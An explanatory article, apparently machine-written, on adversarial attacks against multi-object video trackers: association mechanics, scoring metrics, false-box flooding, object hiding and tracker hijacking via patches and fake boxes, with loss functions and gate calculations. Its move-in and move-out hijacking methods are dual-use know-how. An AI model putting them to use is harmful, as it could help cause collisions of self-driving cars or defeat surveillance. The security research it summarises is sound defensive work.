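# How multi-object trackers can be tricked into mixing up identities: attacks on overlap and appearance matching, and defences

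## How does a tracker decide which detection belongs to which object?

Multi-object tracking means following several objects, usually people or vehicles, through a video and giving each one a lasting identity number. Surveillance systems use it to follow a person through a scene. Self-driving cars use it to record the recent path of everything that moves nearby, so that they can predict where each object will go next. If two pedestrians' numbers are swapped, a guard may end up watching the wrong person, and a car may predict one pedestrian's path from the other's history. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes both as possible consequences of a deliberate attack.

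Trackers also mix up identities without an attacker, when people cross paths or one hides another. Both accidental and deliberate mix-ups arise in the step that links the objects found in a new frame to the objects already recorded. Most of what an attacker can do to a tracker follows from how that step normally works.

The usual design is called tracking-by-detection. An object detector, a neural network trained to find objects in a single image, draws a box, called a detection, around each person or car. The detector processes each frame separately, so its output doesn't link a box in one frame to a box in the next. To make that link, the tracker keeps a track for each object, which is a running record of its identity number, position, velocity and sometimes appearance. The tracker then decides which new detection belongs to which existing track, a step called association.

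### One frame, step by step

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, presented SORT, a tracker that uses only two old, fast methods and ignores what the objects look like. Many later trackers extend SORT, so its cycle is worth learning first.

The cycle begins when the detector returns its boxes for the new frame. SORT keeps only the boxes that the detector rates as more than 50% likely to contain a person.

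Next comes a prediction. Objects move between frames, so the last recorded box of each track is already out of date. SORT moves it forward with a Kalman filter, the standard method for predicting where something will be and correcting the prediction once a measurement arrives. The filter holds a state x for each track: the centre of the box, its area, its aspect ratio, and the speeds at which the centre and the area change. It also holds a matrix P that records how uncertain those numbers are. The prediction assumes that the object keeps its speed:

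x′ = F x

P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The matrix F adds the speed to the position, so the predicted centre of a box at pixel 400 moving 3 pixels per frame is pixel 403. Q adds some uncertainty, because real pedestrians do not move at a constant speed.

The tracker now compares every predicted box with every detection and computes an association cost for each pair, a number that is high when the two fit badly. It rules out the pairs that fit too badly to be believable (the gate) and then looks for the set of one-to-one matches with the lowest total cost. Each track that receives a detection z corrects its state:

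K = P′Hᵀ (H P′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x′ + K (z − H x′)

Here H picks out the parts of the state that a detector can measure, R is the detector's expected error, and K, the gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. In an example with single numbers instead of matrices, a prediction of 403 has a variance of 4 and the detector has a variance of 1. The gain is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so a detection at 410 moves the estimate to 408.6. The correction also changes the estimated speed, which detectors don't measure. A box seven pixels ahead of its prediction raises that speed, so the next prediction lands further ahead. One misplaced box therefore affects later frames too, and attacks on overlap matching exploit this.

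When a track has no matching detection, the tracker uses its predicted position uncorrected. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how the error in that prediction grows. If the estimated position has a random error of standard deviation σ, the speed computed from two such positions is also inaccurate, and after T frames without a detection the predicted position is off by about √2 · T · σ. An error of one pixel grows to about 14 pixels in ten frames. In MOT17, a standard test set of street and shopping-mall videos, pedestrians near the camera are about 50 pixels wide, and objects move on average less than two pixels sideways between frames. So a person who passes behind a pillar for a third of a second can reappear some way from the predicted position.

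The last step creates and deletes tracks. A detection that matches no track may be a new person or a detector error, and a track with no matching detection may belong to someone who has left or someone behind a pillar. Trackers wait before deciding. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines the hit count as the number of frames in which the detector must find an object before it gets a track, and the reserved age as the number of frames a track survives without a match. It cites a recommendation of 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate, which gives 6 and 60 frames for a camera that records 30 frames per second. SORT deletes a track after a single missed frame, partly because its developers did not trust constant-speed predictions for longer, and a person who reappears gets a new number. Other trackers wait 30 frames. In the version of SORT given as pseudocode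 in the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), the count of missed frames returns to zero whenever a track receives a detection, whether or not the match is correct.

Both waiting times protect against occasional detector errors, but they also prolong the effects of a wrong match. With the recommended settings, a track that has drifted off its object can persist for two seconds, and the tracker takes six frames to give the object a new number once it is visible again.

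### Three ways to measure a bad fit

Everything now depends on the association cost. The commonest measure is the overlap of boxes, or intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes, and the matching cost is 1 − IoU. If two boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000 together, so the IoU is 0.67 and the cost 0.33. At 50 pixels apart, the IoU falls to 0.33. IoU depends on the boxes' sizes as well as their positions, which Bewley and colleagues noticed helps when one person walks in front of another. If the detector finds only the nearer person, the box usually fits that person's track better in scale, and the hidden person's track is unmatched for the moment but otherwise unaffected. IoU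 is only useful for matching when the boxes overlap. Cao and colleagues found that in KITTI, a set of driving videos recorded at ten frames per second, a fast car can move so far between frames that its successive boxes do not overlap at all.

The Mahalanobis distance measures position differently. It divides the gap between a detection and the predicted position by the uncertainty of the prediction:

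d² = (z − Hx′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx′), where S = H P′Hᵀ + R

The same gap between a detection and its predicted position produces a smaller d² when the prediction is more uncertain. If a box is 20 pixels off to the side and otherwise exactly as predicted, d² is (20/10)² = 4 with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and (20/5)² = 16 with a standard deviation of 5. Uncertainty grows while a track goes without a detection, so the tracker can then match it to detections from a wider area.

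The third measure ignores position. A re-identification network, trained on many pictures of many people, turns the image inside a box into a list of numbers, the appearance feature. The training pushes features of the same person to point in the same direction and features of different people in different directions. The cost is the cosine distance,

d(f, g) = 1 − (f · g) / (|f| |g|),

which is 0 when two features have the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky (2022), in *BoT-SORT*, plotted these distances for pairs of boxes from MOT17 and chose 0.25 as the line between same person and different person.

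A track has many past appearances, and a tracker must choose which of them to compare with the new one. DeepSORT, the extension of SORT that Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, introduced, keeps the last 100 features of each track in a feature bank and takes the smallest cosine distance to any of them. A person who turns round can still match a view from three seconds ago. So, unfortunately, can a stranger who resembles a single bad entry. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *StrongSORT*, criticised the bank as sensitive to noise in the detections and replaced it with a moving average,

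e_new = 0.9 · e_old + 0.1 · f,

where f is the feature of the detection just matched. One bad feature now carries a weight of only a tenth. On the other hand the average forgets: after seven matches the old features together weigh 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, less than the seven new ones.

### The lowest total wins

The tracker applies its gate first. ByteTrack, an overlap-based tracker introduced in *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), rejects any match with an IoU below 0.2, and Cao and colleagues set their limit at 0.3. DeepSORT gates with the Mahalanobis distance and sets its limit on d² at 9.4877. If the filter's assumptions hold, a correct detection, described by four measurements, falls under that limit 95% of the time. In the example above, the box with d² = 4 passes and the box with d² = 16 fails, even if it matches well in other respects.

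Among the pairs that remain, each track can have at most one detection and each detection at most one track. Suppose the frame contains detections A and B, and there are two tracks, with these costs:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Detection B | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Detection A and track 1 are the best-matching pair. A tracker that took the best pair first would match A with track 1, leaving B with track 2, for a total of 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. Matching A with track 2 and B with track 1 gives a lower total, 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the tracker chooses that assignment.

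The Hungarian algorithm finds this answer without trying every combination, of which there are already 3.6 million for ten tracks and ten detections. It works because subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row or column lowers the total of every complete assignment equally, so the assignment with the lowest total stays the same. Subtracting 0.10 from row A and 0.30 from row B leaves 0 and 0.10 in row A, and 0 and 0.30 in row B. Subtracting 0.10 from the second column then leaves 0 and 0 in row A, and 0 and 0.20 in row B. A complete assignment made only of zeros must have the lowest total, and the only one here pairs A with track 2 and B with track 1. Its total in the original table is 0.50, the sum of the amounts subtracted. Larger tables need further rounds of the same kind.

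The crossed assignment had the lower total because moving A from track 1 to track 2 added 0.10, while moving B from track 2 to track 1 subtracted 0.30. The track number A receives therefore depends on how well B fits each track, and an attacker may be able to change A's number by changing B. The attacker only has to make the wrong assignment's total slightly smaller than the right one's, with every pair in it inside the gate, even if the wrong matches don't look good individually.

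### Trackers that use motion, and trackers that add appearance

SORT, ByteTrack and OC-SORT, the tracker of Cao and colleagues, match by motion and overlap. ByteTrack also uses low-confidence detections that other trackers discard, because a half-hidden person often gets a low-scoring box. It matches boxes scoring above 0.6 first, then tries to match the low-scoring ones to the remaining tracks. The second round uses overlap alone, even in versions that use appearance in the first, because Zhang and colleagues found features from blurred or half-hidden people unreliable. OC-SORT adds a term to the overlap cost, with a weight of 0.2, that penalises a detection lying in a different direction from the object's previous motion. When OC-SORT matches a lost track to a new detection, it corrects its filter by drawing a straight path between the last box before the gap and the first one after it,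 then rerunning the filter along that path.

DeepSORT, StrongSORT, BoT-SORT and Deep OC-SORT also use appearance, but they differ in how much weight they give position. DeepSORT's formula allows a weighted mixture of the two costs, but Wojke and colleagues set the weight of position to zero in their experiments. Position therefore acts only as the gate, and cosine distance alone determines the matches within it. DeepSORT matches the most recently seen tracks first. It ends with a round of plain IoU matching on the leftover tracks and detections, which can recover a match for a person whose appearance has changed suddenly, for instance because something now covers half of them. An attack on DeepSORT's appearance matching therefore still has to account for position at the gate, and possibly for overlap in the final round.

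StrongSORT puts position back into the matching cost, but gives it a weight of only 0.02, against 0.98 for appearance. It also drops the rule about which tracks are matched first. Du and colleagues found that this rule holds back a tracker with better components.

Of BoT-SORT's two versions, only BoT-SORT-ReID uses appearance. For each pair of track and detection, it takes the smaller of the IoU cost and half the cosine distance, but it considers appearance only if the cosine distance is below 0.25 and the IoU cost is below 0.5. A pair with an IoU cost of 0.40 and a cosine distance of 0.20 therefore gets a cost of 0.10. Because of the IoU limit, appearance can lower the cost only of nearby matches.

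*Deep OC-SORT* (Maggiolino, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) adds appearance matching to OC-SORT, with a weight that varies between track-detection pairs. Appearance gets more weight when a track resembles one detection strongly and the next-best only weakly, and less when it resembles several about equally, as it would among people in uniform. The track's stored appearance feature is a moving average, to which a detection at full confidence contributes 5% and one at the bottom of the accepted range contributes nothing.

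There are also trackers that learn to associate inside a single network and have no separate matching step. They raise different questions.

### How researchers score the result

Comparing trackers, or measuring what an attack did to one, takes a score, and the choice of score matters more than one might expect. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, give the formulas for the three in common use. The oldest, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), counts errors:

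MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / (true objects in all frames)

An identity switch is an error in which an object's number changes. IDF1 measures how consistently identities are kept. It pairs each true object with one track for the whole video and counts the boxes that agree with the pairing (IDTP), the tracker's boxes that do not (IDFP) and the true boxes left over (IDFN):

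IDF1 = 2 IDTP / (2 IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) combines DetA, a score for finding objects, with AssA, a score for keeping their identities. At a given threshold for how much predicted boxes must overlap the true ones, HOTA is √(DetA · AssA). The published figure is an average over several thresholds. Higher is better for all three scores.

MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA can give very different scores for the same tracking result. Suppose two people appear in all 500 frames of a video and the detector finds both perfectly, but halfway through the tracker swaps their ID numbers and never swaps them back. MOTA is still 99.8%, because there are only two identity switches among 1,000 ground-truth boxes. IDF1 is 50%, because each person has the right number for half the time. AssA is 33%, which gives a HOTA of 58%. An attacker who swaps identities without affecting detections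 can therefore leave MOTA almost unchanged, so claims about such attacks need support from IDF1, AssA or a direct count of the swaps.

HOTA scores also allow a first comparison of the two kinds of matching without an attack. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, ran one tracker with the same detector and changed only the matching cost. They used MOT17, the denser crowds of MOT20, and DanceTrack, which shows groups of similar-looking dancers who move irregularly.

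| HOTA, by association cost | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 68.62 | 68.26 | 60.17 |
| Appearance only | 68.53 | 64.95 | 31.59 |
| Weighted sum of both | 68.94 | 68.42 | 62.85 |

Even without an attack, neither overlap nor appearance is the stronger measure on every dataset. On MOT17, the choice of measure hardly matters. On videos of dancers, appearance alone is close to useless, yet adding it to position brings the largest gain in the table. The ranking reverses on BDD100K, a set of driving videos with strong camera movement and few labelled frames per second, where Zhang and colleagues got much better results from appearance than from overlap in ByteTrack's first round of matching.

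### What an attacker may know and control

Many attacks on trackers start from an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that causes a neural network to make errors and is often too small for a person to notice. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, a detector turns an image x into a set of detections H(x), and the attacker looks for a change δ such that H(x + δ) differs from H(x) while no pixel changes by more than a fixed small amount. The search resembles training a network, except that the attacker adjusts the image to produce errors instead of adjusting the network to reduce them. The attacker can compute a new δ for every frame or a single universal δ that works on many frames, but less well.

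Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has its models and settings and can calculate the effect of each change in advance. A black-box attacker does not, and commonly prepares the attack on a substitute, hoping it will also work on the target. Wang and colleagues use SORT as their substitute, reasoning that trackers with a similar design will have the same weaknesses. Attackers may also know about any defence in place. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive, and a defence needs to face such attacks to be seriously tested.

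Attackers differ even more in what they control. The most powerful can alter any pixel of any frame before the tracker receives it. Some of the best-known identity attacks assume this, but Wang and colleagues object that an attacker with full read and write access to the video feed is unusual. A weaker attacker controls only a patch, such as a printed sticker on the back of a car. Jia and colleagues confine their changes to such a patch, though they computed the effect on recorded driving videos. A real patch would also have to work as distance, angle and light change.

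The weakest attacker controls only its own movement. Wang and colleagues study a pedestrian or driver whom the tracker is already following. This attacker moves so that a nearby target, a person or vehicle of the same class, takes over the attacker's number, while the attacker continues under another. They call this an identity transfer. The attacker must know where the camera is and which way it points, and must be able to see the target. A person can carry out a simple manoeuvre by eye, or, in a more demanding version, a robot or automated car can compute its path as the target moves. In both cases the camera records what really happened, so a defence that searches the image for altered pixels will not detect the attack.

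## Is fooling the object detector enough to break the tracks?

The simplest way to attack a tracker is to attack its detector and ignore the matching step. Researchers could fool detectors before anyone had attacked a multi-object tracker. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) altered images so that two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, gave wrong results. An attack that makes the detector miss objects is called a false-negative attack. Other attacks make it report many objects that are not there.

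Researchers disagree about whether fooling the object detector is enough to break the tracks. Jia and colleagues say in their paper's title that fooling detection alone is not enough, but Wu and colleagues later concluded that perturbing the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracking system.

### Hiding one object for two seconds

A tracker deletes a car's track only after the car goes undetected for a set number of consecutive frames, called the reserved age. The recommended value is twice the frame rate, or 60 frames at 30 frames per second. A single match restarts the count, so an attack that fails in every sixtieth frame never deletes the track, even though it hides the car in 98.3% of frames. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98%. The highest rate they knew of from a road test, with a car driving at 30 km/h, was 72%.

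The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker claim. A success rate above 98.3% guarantees an unbroken run of 60 successful frames somewhere in a long video, because there are too few failures to prevent one. Below that rate, whether such a run occurs depends on when the failures happen. If each frame were an independent trial, a 72% attack would hide the car throughout a given 60 frames with a probability of 0.72⁶⁰, about three in a billion. But failures probably cluster, since a printed patch may fail while the car is far away and work once it is close. An attack that fails for two seconds and then works for two seconds deletes the track with a success rate of only 50%.

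The threshold also depends on the settings. At ten frames per second, the same rule gives a reserved age of 20 frames and a threshold of 95%. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often use smaller values than the recommended ones, and also tested a reserved age of five frames. The original SORT tolerates no missed frames, so hiding the car once is enough to break the track.

A track can also lose its object before the tracker deletes it. While the car is hidden, its predicted box continues in a straight line. If the car's heading relative to the camera changes meanwhile, the next detection may not match that box. In the 20 driving clips Jia and colleagues used, hiding the target for fewer than 60 frames succeeded in up to about 25% of cases for this reason. Their attack, tracker hijacking, also moves the target's box, and it succeeded nearly every time after three frames.

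Short gaps in detection did much more damage to pedestrian tracking. In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid people from ByteTrack and from FairMOT, a tracker that computes boxes and appearance features in one network. Such trackers typically keep a lost track for 30 frames, and the attacker could alter at most 20. Even so, 62% to 93% of the targets lost their original track, depending on the tracker and dataset. Random noise had this effect in fewer than 10% of cases.

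However, these targets were unusually vulnerable, because Lin and colleagues attacked only people whose boxes overlapped someone else's with an IoU above 0.2. When two people overlap and the detector returns only one box, the tracker can match it to only one of their tracks, and a small prediction error may be enough to cause the wrong match. The 60-frame rule therefore describes an isolated object that moves predictably, and people in a crowd are easier to separate from their tracks.

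### Flooding the tracker with false boxes

The other kind of detector attack exploits how a detector removes duplicate boxes. For every image, YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes, nearly all of them useless. It drops those with low confidence and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain.

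Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, designed a perturbation that defeats both filters. It raises the confidence of the candidates, so they pass the first, and it shrinks them until they no longer overlap, which leaves the second with nothing to delete. In the cheapest version, the attacker minimises the average of

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

over all candidates of the chosen class. The attack raised the share of false boxes in the detector's output to 99.9%.

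Wu and colleagues use a similar loss, a fraction with the confidence and class probability of the candidate boxes in the numerator and the squares of their areas in the denominator. The attacker changes the pixels to increase this fraction, which favours many confident, tiny boxes. The loss does not include tracks, speeds or identity numbers.

There was some reason to expect trackers to cope with this. *MOTChallenge* (2020), an analysis of trackers entered in the benchmark of that name, found that the best trackers removed a large share of their detectors' false alarms. The hit count, for instance, screens out brief false alarms. Wu and colleagues asked whether such standard components also protect against an attack.

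The driving videos came from seven maps in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the attack ran on 300 consecutive frames from each. The detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 were paired with four trackers: SORT, DeepSORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT. The attacker could alter the whole image but took only one optimisation step per frame, carrying the perturbation over to the next. The attack therefore built up gradually, so false boxes were rare in the first frames and tracking was hardly affected.

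After that, HOTA with YOLOv3 fell from 53.45–56.19%, depending on the tracker, to 14.85–17.03%. With YOLOv4, which produced fewer and larger false boxes, it fell to 25.06–26.86%. The hit count probably gave little protection because the perturbation changed only slightly between frames, so many false boxes stayed in place long enough to get tracks.

### How a score can fall to −772.60%

The lowest MOTA in the benchmark was −772.60%. MOTA has no lower limit because it subtracts every false object a tracker reports, and a tracker can report any number of them. *HOTA* (2020) lists this among MOTA's faults and introduces the HOTA score, which always lies between 0 and 1.

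A MOTA of −772.60% means about 8.7 errors for every true box. In any one frame, the tracker can miss an object or switch its ID, but not both, so misses and switches account for at most one error per true box. The rest, at least 7.7 per true box, must be false boxes that the tracker reported.

False detections can lower these scores without any mixed-up identities. Suppose every frame of a video contains ten cars, and the tracker finds all ten and keeps their identities correct throughout, but also reports 87 nonexistent objects per frame. MOTA is then 1 − 87/10, or −770%. IDF1 is 19%, because it also counts the false boxes. AssA is 100%, but DetA is only 10/97, about 10%, which gives a HOTA of 32%.

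When an attack floods the tracker with false boxes, low scores are weak evidence that real objects lost their identities. Wu and colleagues report HOTA without separating association accuracy (AssA) from detection accuracy (DetA). Their results show that the tracker's output becomes useless during the attack, but not how many real cars received the wrong ID.

### Damage during the attack and damage afterwards

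The two papers also measured different things. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target could not rejoin its track after the attack stopped. Wu and colleagues scored the tracker during an attack that lasted 300 frames, five times the reserved age in Jia and colleagues' argument. An attacker who controls every frame for that long could also satisfy the 60-frame condition. The results are compatible, because hiding one object for a few frames usually leaves its track intact, while flooding every frame ruins the output for as long as the attack lasts.

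In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested whether a short flood does lasting damage. They attacked three frames of each video segment and left those frames out of the scores. They then waited one more frame for the Kalman filter to settle and counted the objects whose identity had changed. They compared the two simpler attacks with their own, F&F, which combines hiding objects with carefully placed false boxes. ByteTrack and SORT used the same type of detector, YOLOX.

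| Identities switched after three attacked frames | MOT17 | MOT20 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack, objects hidden | 3.45% | 0.35% |
| ByteTrack, Daedalus | 51.21% | 80.96% |
| SORT, objects hidden | 4.02% | 0.78% |
| SORT, Daedalus | 8.48% | 6.32% |

The table supports Jia and colleagues on brief hiding, since almost every track survived, even in the dense crowds of MOT20. Lin and colleagues got their much higher rates when they attacked up to 20 frames and chose targets that overlapped someone else.

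The Daedalus results depend heavily on the tracker, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the gate. In their test, ByteTrack accepted matches down to an IoU of 0.1, and SORT only down to 0.3. If a false box lies entirely inside a person's predicted box, the IoU is the fraction of the predicted box's area that it fills. A false box half as wide and half as tall has an IoU of 0.25, so ByteTrack can match it to the person's track but SORT cannot. Once a track has followed a false box, its position and speed are wrong, and the person's real box may go to another track when the attack ends. Daedalus affected ByteTrack less on MOT17, where some people appear very large, because a tiny box fills too little of a large one to pass even ByteTrack's looser gate.

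In *BankTweak*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe both false-negative attacks and Daedalus as harmful only in the attacked frames. Their measurements support this for false-negative attacks but not for Daedalus. Attacking five frames with Daedalus lowered DeepSORT's IDF1 on MOT20 from 85.8 to 73.5, even with those frames excluded from the scores. StrongSORT lost less than two points. They suggest the difference arises because DeepSORT matches the most recently seen tracks first, which can leave older tracks with only false boxes to match.

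Shin and colleagues also tested a short flood of false boxes on MOT17. Daedalus raised detections to about 7.2 per real person, but DeepSORT turned these into only about 2.0 tracked identities per person. Five frames was long enough for the tracker to reject most of the false boxes. In the worst case in Wu and colleagues' much longer attack, at least 7.7 per true object got through.

Damage that ends with the attack can still be serious. *MOTChallenge* found that even the best trackers reduced the number of missed objects only slightly, so they rarely fill the gaps that a detector leaves. A tracker may keep a hidden car's track in memory and still omit the car from its output. For a self-driving car, missing the vehicle ahead for half a second could matter more than giving it the wrong identity number afterwards. A lasting identity switch is the greater harm in a surveillance system that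 follows one person through a building.

### How far the newer result reaches

Wu and colleagues attacked two old detectors, YOLOv3 (2018) and YOLOv4 (2020), and YOLOv4 held up better. Later detectors can be vulnerable too, since Zhou and colleagues' floods worked against YOLOX (2021). Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues found in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) that Daedalus also damages several trackers that learn to associate, though the effect varies widely. But the size of the collapse in the CARLA benchmark may be specific to the detectors used there.

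Wu and colleagues also used simulated scenes and added the perturbation directly to the digital images. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about what an attacker limited to a patch on a car could do, the case Jia and colleagues had in mind.

They did test one attack that needs less computation, a universal perturbation reused for every frame. They trained it on one map for 100 rounds and applied it to all seven. It lowered MOTA with both detectors, though generally less than the frame-by-frame attack did. They chose the training map because the perturbation trained on it generalised best to the others, a choice a real attacker might not be able to make beforehand.

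YOLOv3 also labelled most of the false boxes from this perturbation as birds, and YOLOv4 labelled most of them as chairs. A system that tracks only vehicles would discard such boxes before matching, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the attack. They suggest training the perturbation to produce false boxes of chosen classes, such as cars, but they did not test this.

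## How do attackers exploit matching by box overlap?

When a detector misses an object for a few frames, the tracker moves the object's track forward at its last known speed, and the object usually rejoins the track once it is detected again. Tracker hijacking, the attack that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, exploits this mechanism. The attacker hides the object and gives the tracker one wrong box that it will accept. The Kalman filter computes a false speed from that box, and its predictions then move the track away from the object.

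### Tracker hijacking, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car is following a car that carries a patch an attacker designed. Before the attack, each new box around the car in front overlaps well with the track's predicted box, so that car keeps its identity number.

In the first attacked frame, the patch makes the detector miss the true box and report a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The true box has to disappear because it would overlap the prediction far more than the fake one, and the tracker would match it instead. The fake is then normally the only detection near the prediction, so the tracker matches it to the track. The filter moves the track's position towards the fake box and updates its velocity as if the car had started to move sideways.

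When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true place again, but the track's predicted box has moved away. If the two boxes overlap too little to pass the gate, the car cannot rejoin its track. With the recommended waiting times, the hijacked track continues on its false course for two seconds, and the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in those 0.2 seconds.

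Jia and colleagues describe two dangerous uses of the patch. In a "move-in" attack, the patch is on a parked car and makes that car's track appear to cut in front of the self-driving car, which may then make an emergency stop. In a "move-out" attack, the patch is on the car in front and makes that car's track appear to leave the lane, so the self-driving car may run into the car.

Hijacking alone doesn't exchange two identities. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful when, after it stops, the object's box no longer matches any existing track, and the object later gets a new number. The kind of identity transfer Wang and colleagues study also needs a second object positioned to take over the abandoned track.

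### How far can the fake box move?

The gate limits the size of the lie. Take two boxes of the same height, both 100 pixels wide, with one of them s pixels to the side of the other. They share a strip 100 − s pixels wide and together cover 100 + s, so

IoU = (100 − s) / (100 + s).

If a box is 100 pixels wide, a tracker that rejects matches below an IoU of 0.3 accepts a sideways shift of up to about 54 pixels. The largest accepted shift rises to about 67 pixels at a limit of 0.2 and 82 pixels at 0.1.

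Jia and colleagues write the choice of shift as a constrained optimisation. Let d be the true detection, T the track, δ the shift and M the association cost. The attacker solves

maximise M(d + δ, T) over δ,

subject to M(d + δ, T) ≤ λ and IoU(d + δ, patch) > γ.

The attacker maximises the matching cost because the worst match that the tracker still accepts pulls the track furthest. The first constraint, with its limit λ, is the gate. The second keeps the fake box in contact with the patch, because altered pixels influence a detector most strongly nearby.

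To solve this, Jia and colleagues move the box step by step in the chosen direction, run the tracker on each position, and keep the last position the tracker still matches. That requires a working copy of the tracker. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later hijacking attack, requires detailed knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. The researchers reason that overlap limits differ little between trackers, so they shift the fake box until its IoU with the true box reaches a general threshold.

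### What the filter learns from one false box

Whether the car can rejoin its track depends on how strongly the filter reacts to the fake box. A simplified filter multiplies the gap between the detected and predicted positions by two fixed numbers. It adds the gap times the position gain a to its position estimate, and the gap times the velocity gain b to its speed estimate. Suppose an object is stationary at position 0 and the tracker accepts a fake box at s. The estimated position becomes a·s and the estimated speed b·s per frame, so the predicted position for the next frame is (a + b)·s.

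With a position gain of 0.8 and a velocity gain of 0.5, a fake shift of 50 pixels moves the estimate by 40 pixels and gives it a speed of 25 pixels per frame. The next prediction is therefore 65 pixels from the object. Its IoU with the true box is 35/165 = 0.21, so a gate at 0.3 rejects the true box. The next two predictions are 90 and 115 pixels away, and at 115 pixels the boxes no longer overlap.

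With gains of 0.4 and 0.1, the same fake box moves the next prediction only 25 pixels. The prediction's IoU with the true box is then 75/125 = 0.60, so the tracker accepts the true box, and the filter's predictions return to the object over the following frames.

A cautious filter that withstands one fake box can still lose its object after a second. The gate is centred on the prediction, which has already moved 25 pixels, so the second fake box can lie 50 pixels beyond that, at 75. The estimate then moves to 45 with a speed of 10, and the next prediction is at 55 pixels, where the IoU with the true box is 0.29. The attacker could instead fake a single box and then hide the object while the track drifts at 5 pixels per frame, which takes six more frames in this example. Jia and colleagues point out that only the first attacked frame needs a fake box, and that hiding the object is enough after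 that. This works best when the first box has produced a large false speed.

In a real Kalman filter, the noise settings determine the two gains. Jia and colleagues vary the measurement noise, which is the detector's expected error. The lower it is, the more weight the filter gives to each new box. The gains below follow from their published filter matrices, for a filter that has been running for a while with a time step of one frame. The last two columns apply these gains to the still object and the 50-pixel shift.

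| Noise setting | Position gain | Velocity gain | Next prediction | IoU with true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 122 pixels | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 94 pixels | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 63 pixels | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 38 pixels | 0.45 |

A velocity gain above 1 makes sense because an object that starts from rest and accelerates steadily over 50 pixels in one frame ends the frame at twice its average speed. A filter that gives full weight to the box estimates a velocity close to that.

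In this calculation, one fake box is enough at the three lower settings but fails at a setting of 10. Jia and colleagues likewise expect a high noise setting to make hijacking a little harder. However, a high setting also makes the filter react slowly when a real car turns or brakes.

### Making the detector report the fake box

The attacker cannot write a box into the tracker directly. The patch has to make the detector produce it, and this turned out to be the harder half of the attack. Jia and colleagues search for pixels in the patch area that minimise L₁ + μL₂, where L₁ erases the true box, L₂ creates the fake one and μ sets the balance between them:

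L₁ = Σ [ Cᵢ² − CE(pᵢ, c) ]

L₂ = Σ [ (xᵢ − x\*)² + (yᵢ − y\*)² + (√wᵢ − √w\*)² + (√hᵢ − √h\*)² + (1 − Cᵢ)² + CE(pᵢ, c) ]

The sums run over the detector's candidate boxes that contain the centre of the planned fake box. Cᵢ is a candidate's confidence, and x, y, w and h are its centre, width and height. A star marks the values the attacker wants. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the detector gives a low probability to the class c, here "car". Minimising L₁ lowers a candidate's confidence and pushes its class away from c. Minimising L₂ moves a candidate to the planned place and shape, raises its confidence and pushes its class towards c.

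As published, the two terms push the same candidates in opposite directions. Considering only the confidence C, the sum C² + μ(1 − C)² is smallest at C = μ/(1 + μ), which is 0.09 for μ = 0.1, 0.5 for μ = 1 and 0.91 for μ = 10. At μ = 1, the two class terms cancel exactly. A low μ therefore favours erasing every box near the car and a high μ favours keeping them all, but the attack needs one box to vanish and its neighbour to appear.

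Ma and colleagues saw this pattern when they reproduced the attack with those three weights. The car's box disappeared at low weights, while at high weights it hardly changed or the detector reported several boxes. They attribute the failure to the search process, in which the fake box starts with such low confidence that the signal for raising it is weak and the position terms outweigh it.

They solve this by pursuing one goal at a time. While the detector's output lacks the fake box or still contains the true one, the search changes only confidences. Once the fake box is present and the true one is gone, the search refines only position and shape.

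### How often hijacking succeeds

Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from BDD100K and picked 20 of them by hand, ten for each use of the attack. In each clip, they marked a small area on the back of one vehicle as the patch. They used YOLOv3 as the detector and matched by IoU alone. At noise settings in the usual range of 0.01 to 10, the attack needed two to three frames on average. It succeeded nearly every time after three frames, while hiding the car for three frames usually failed.

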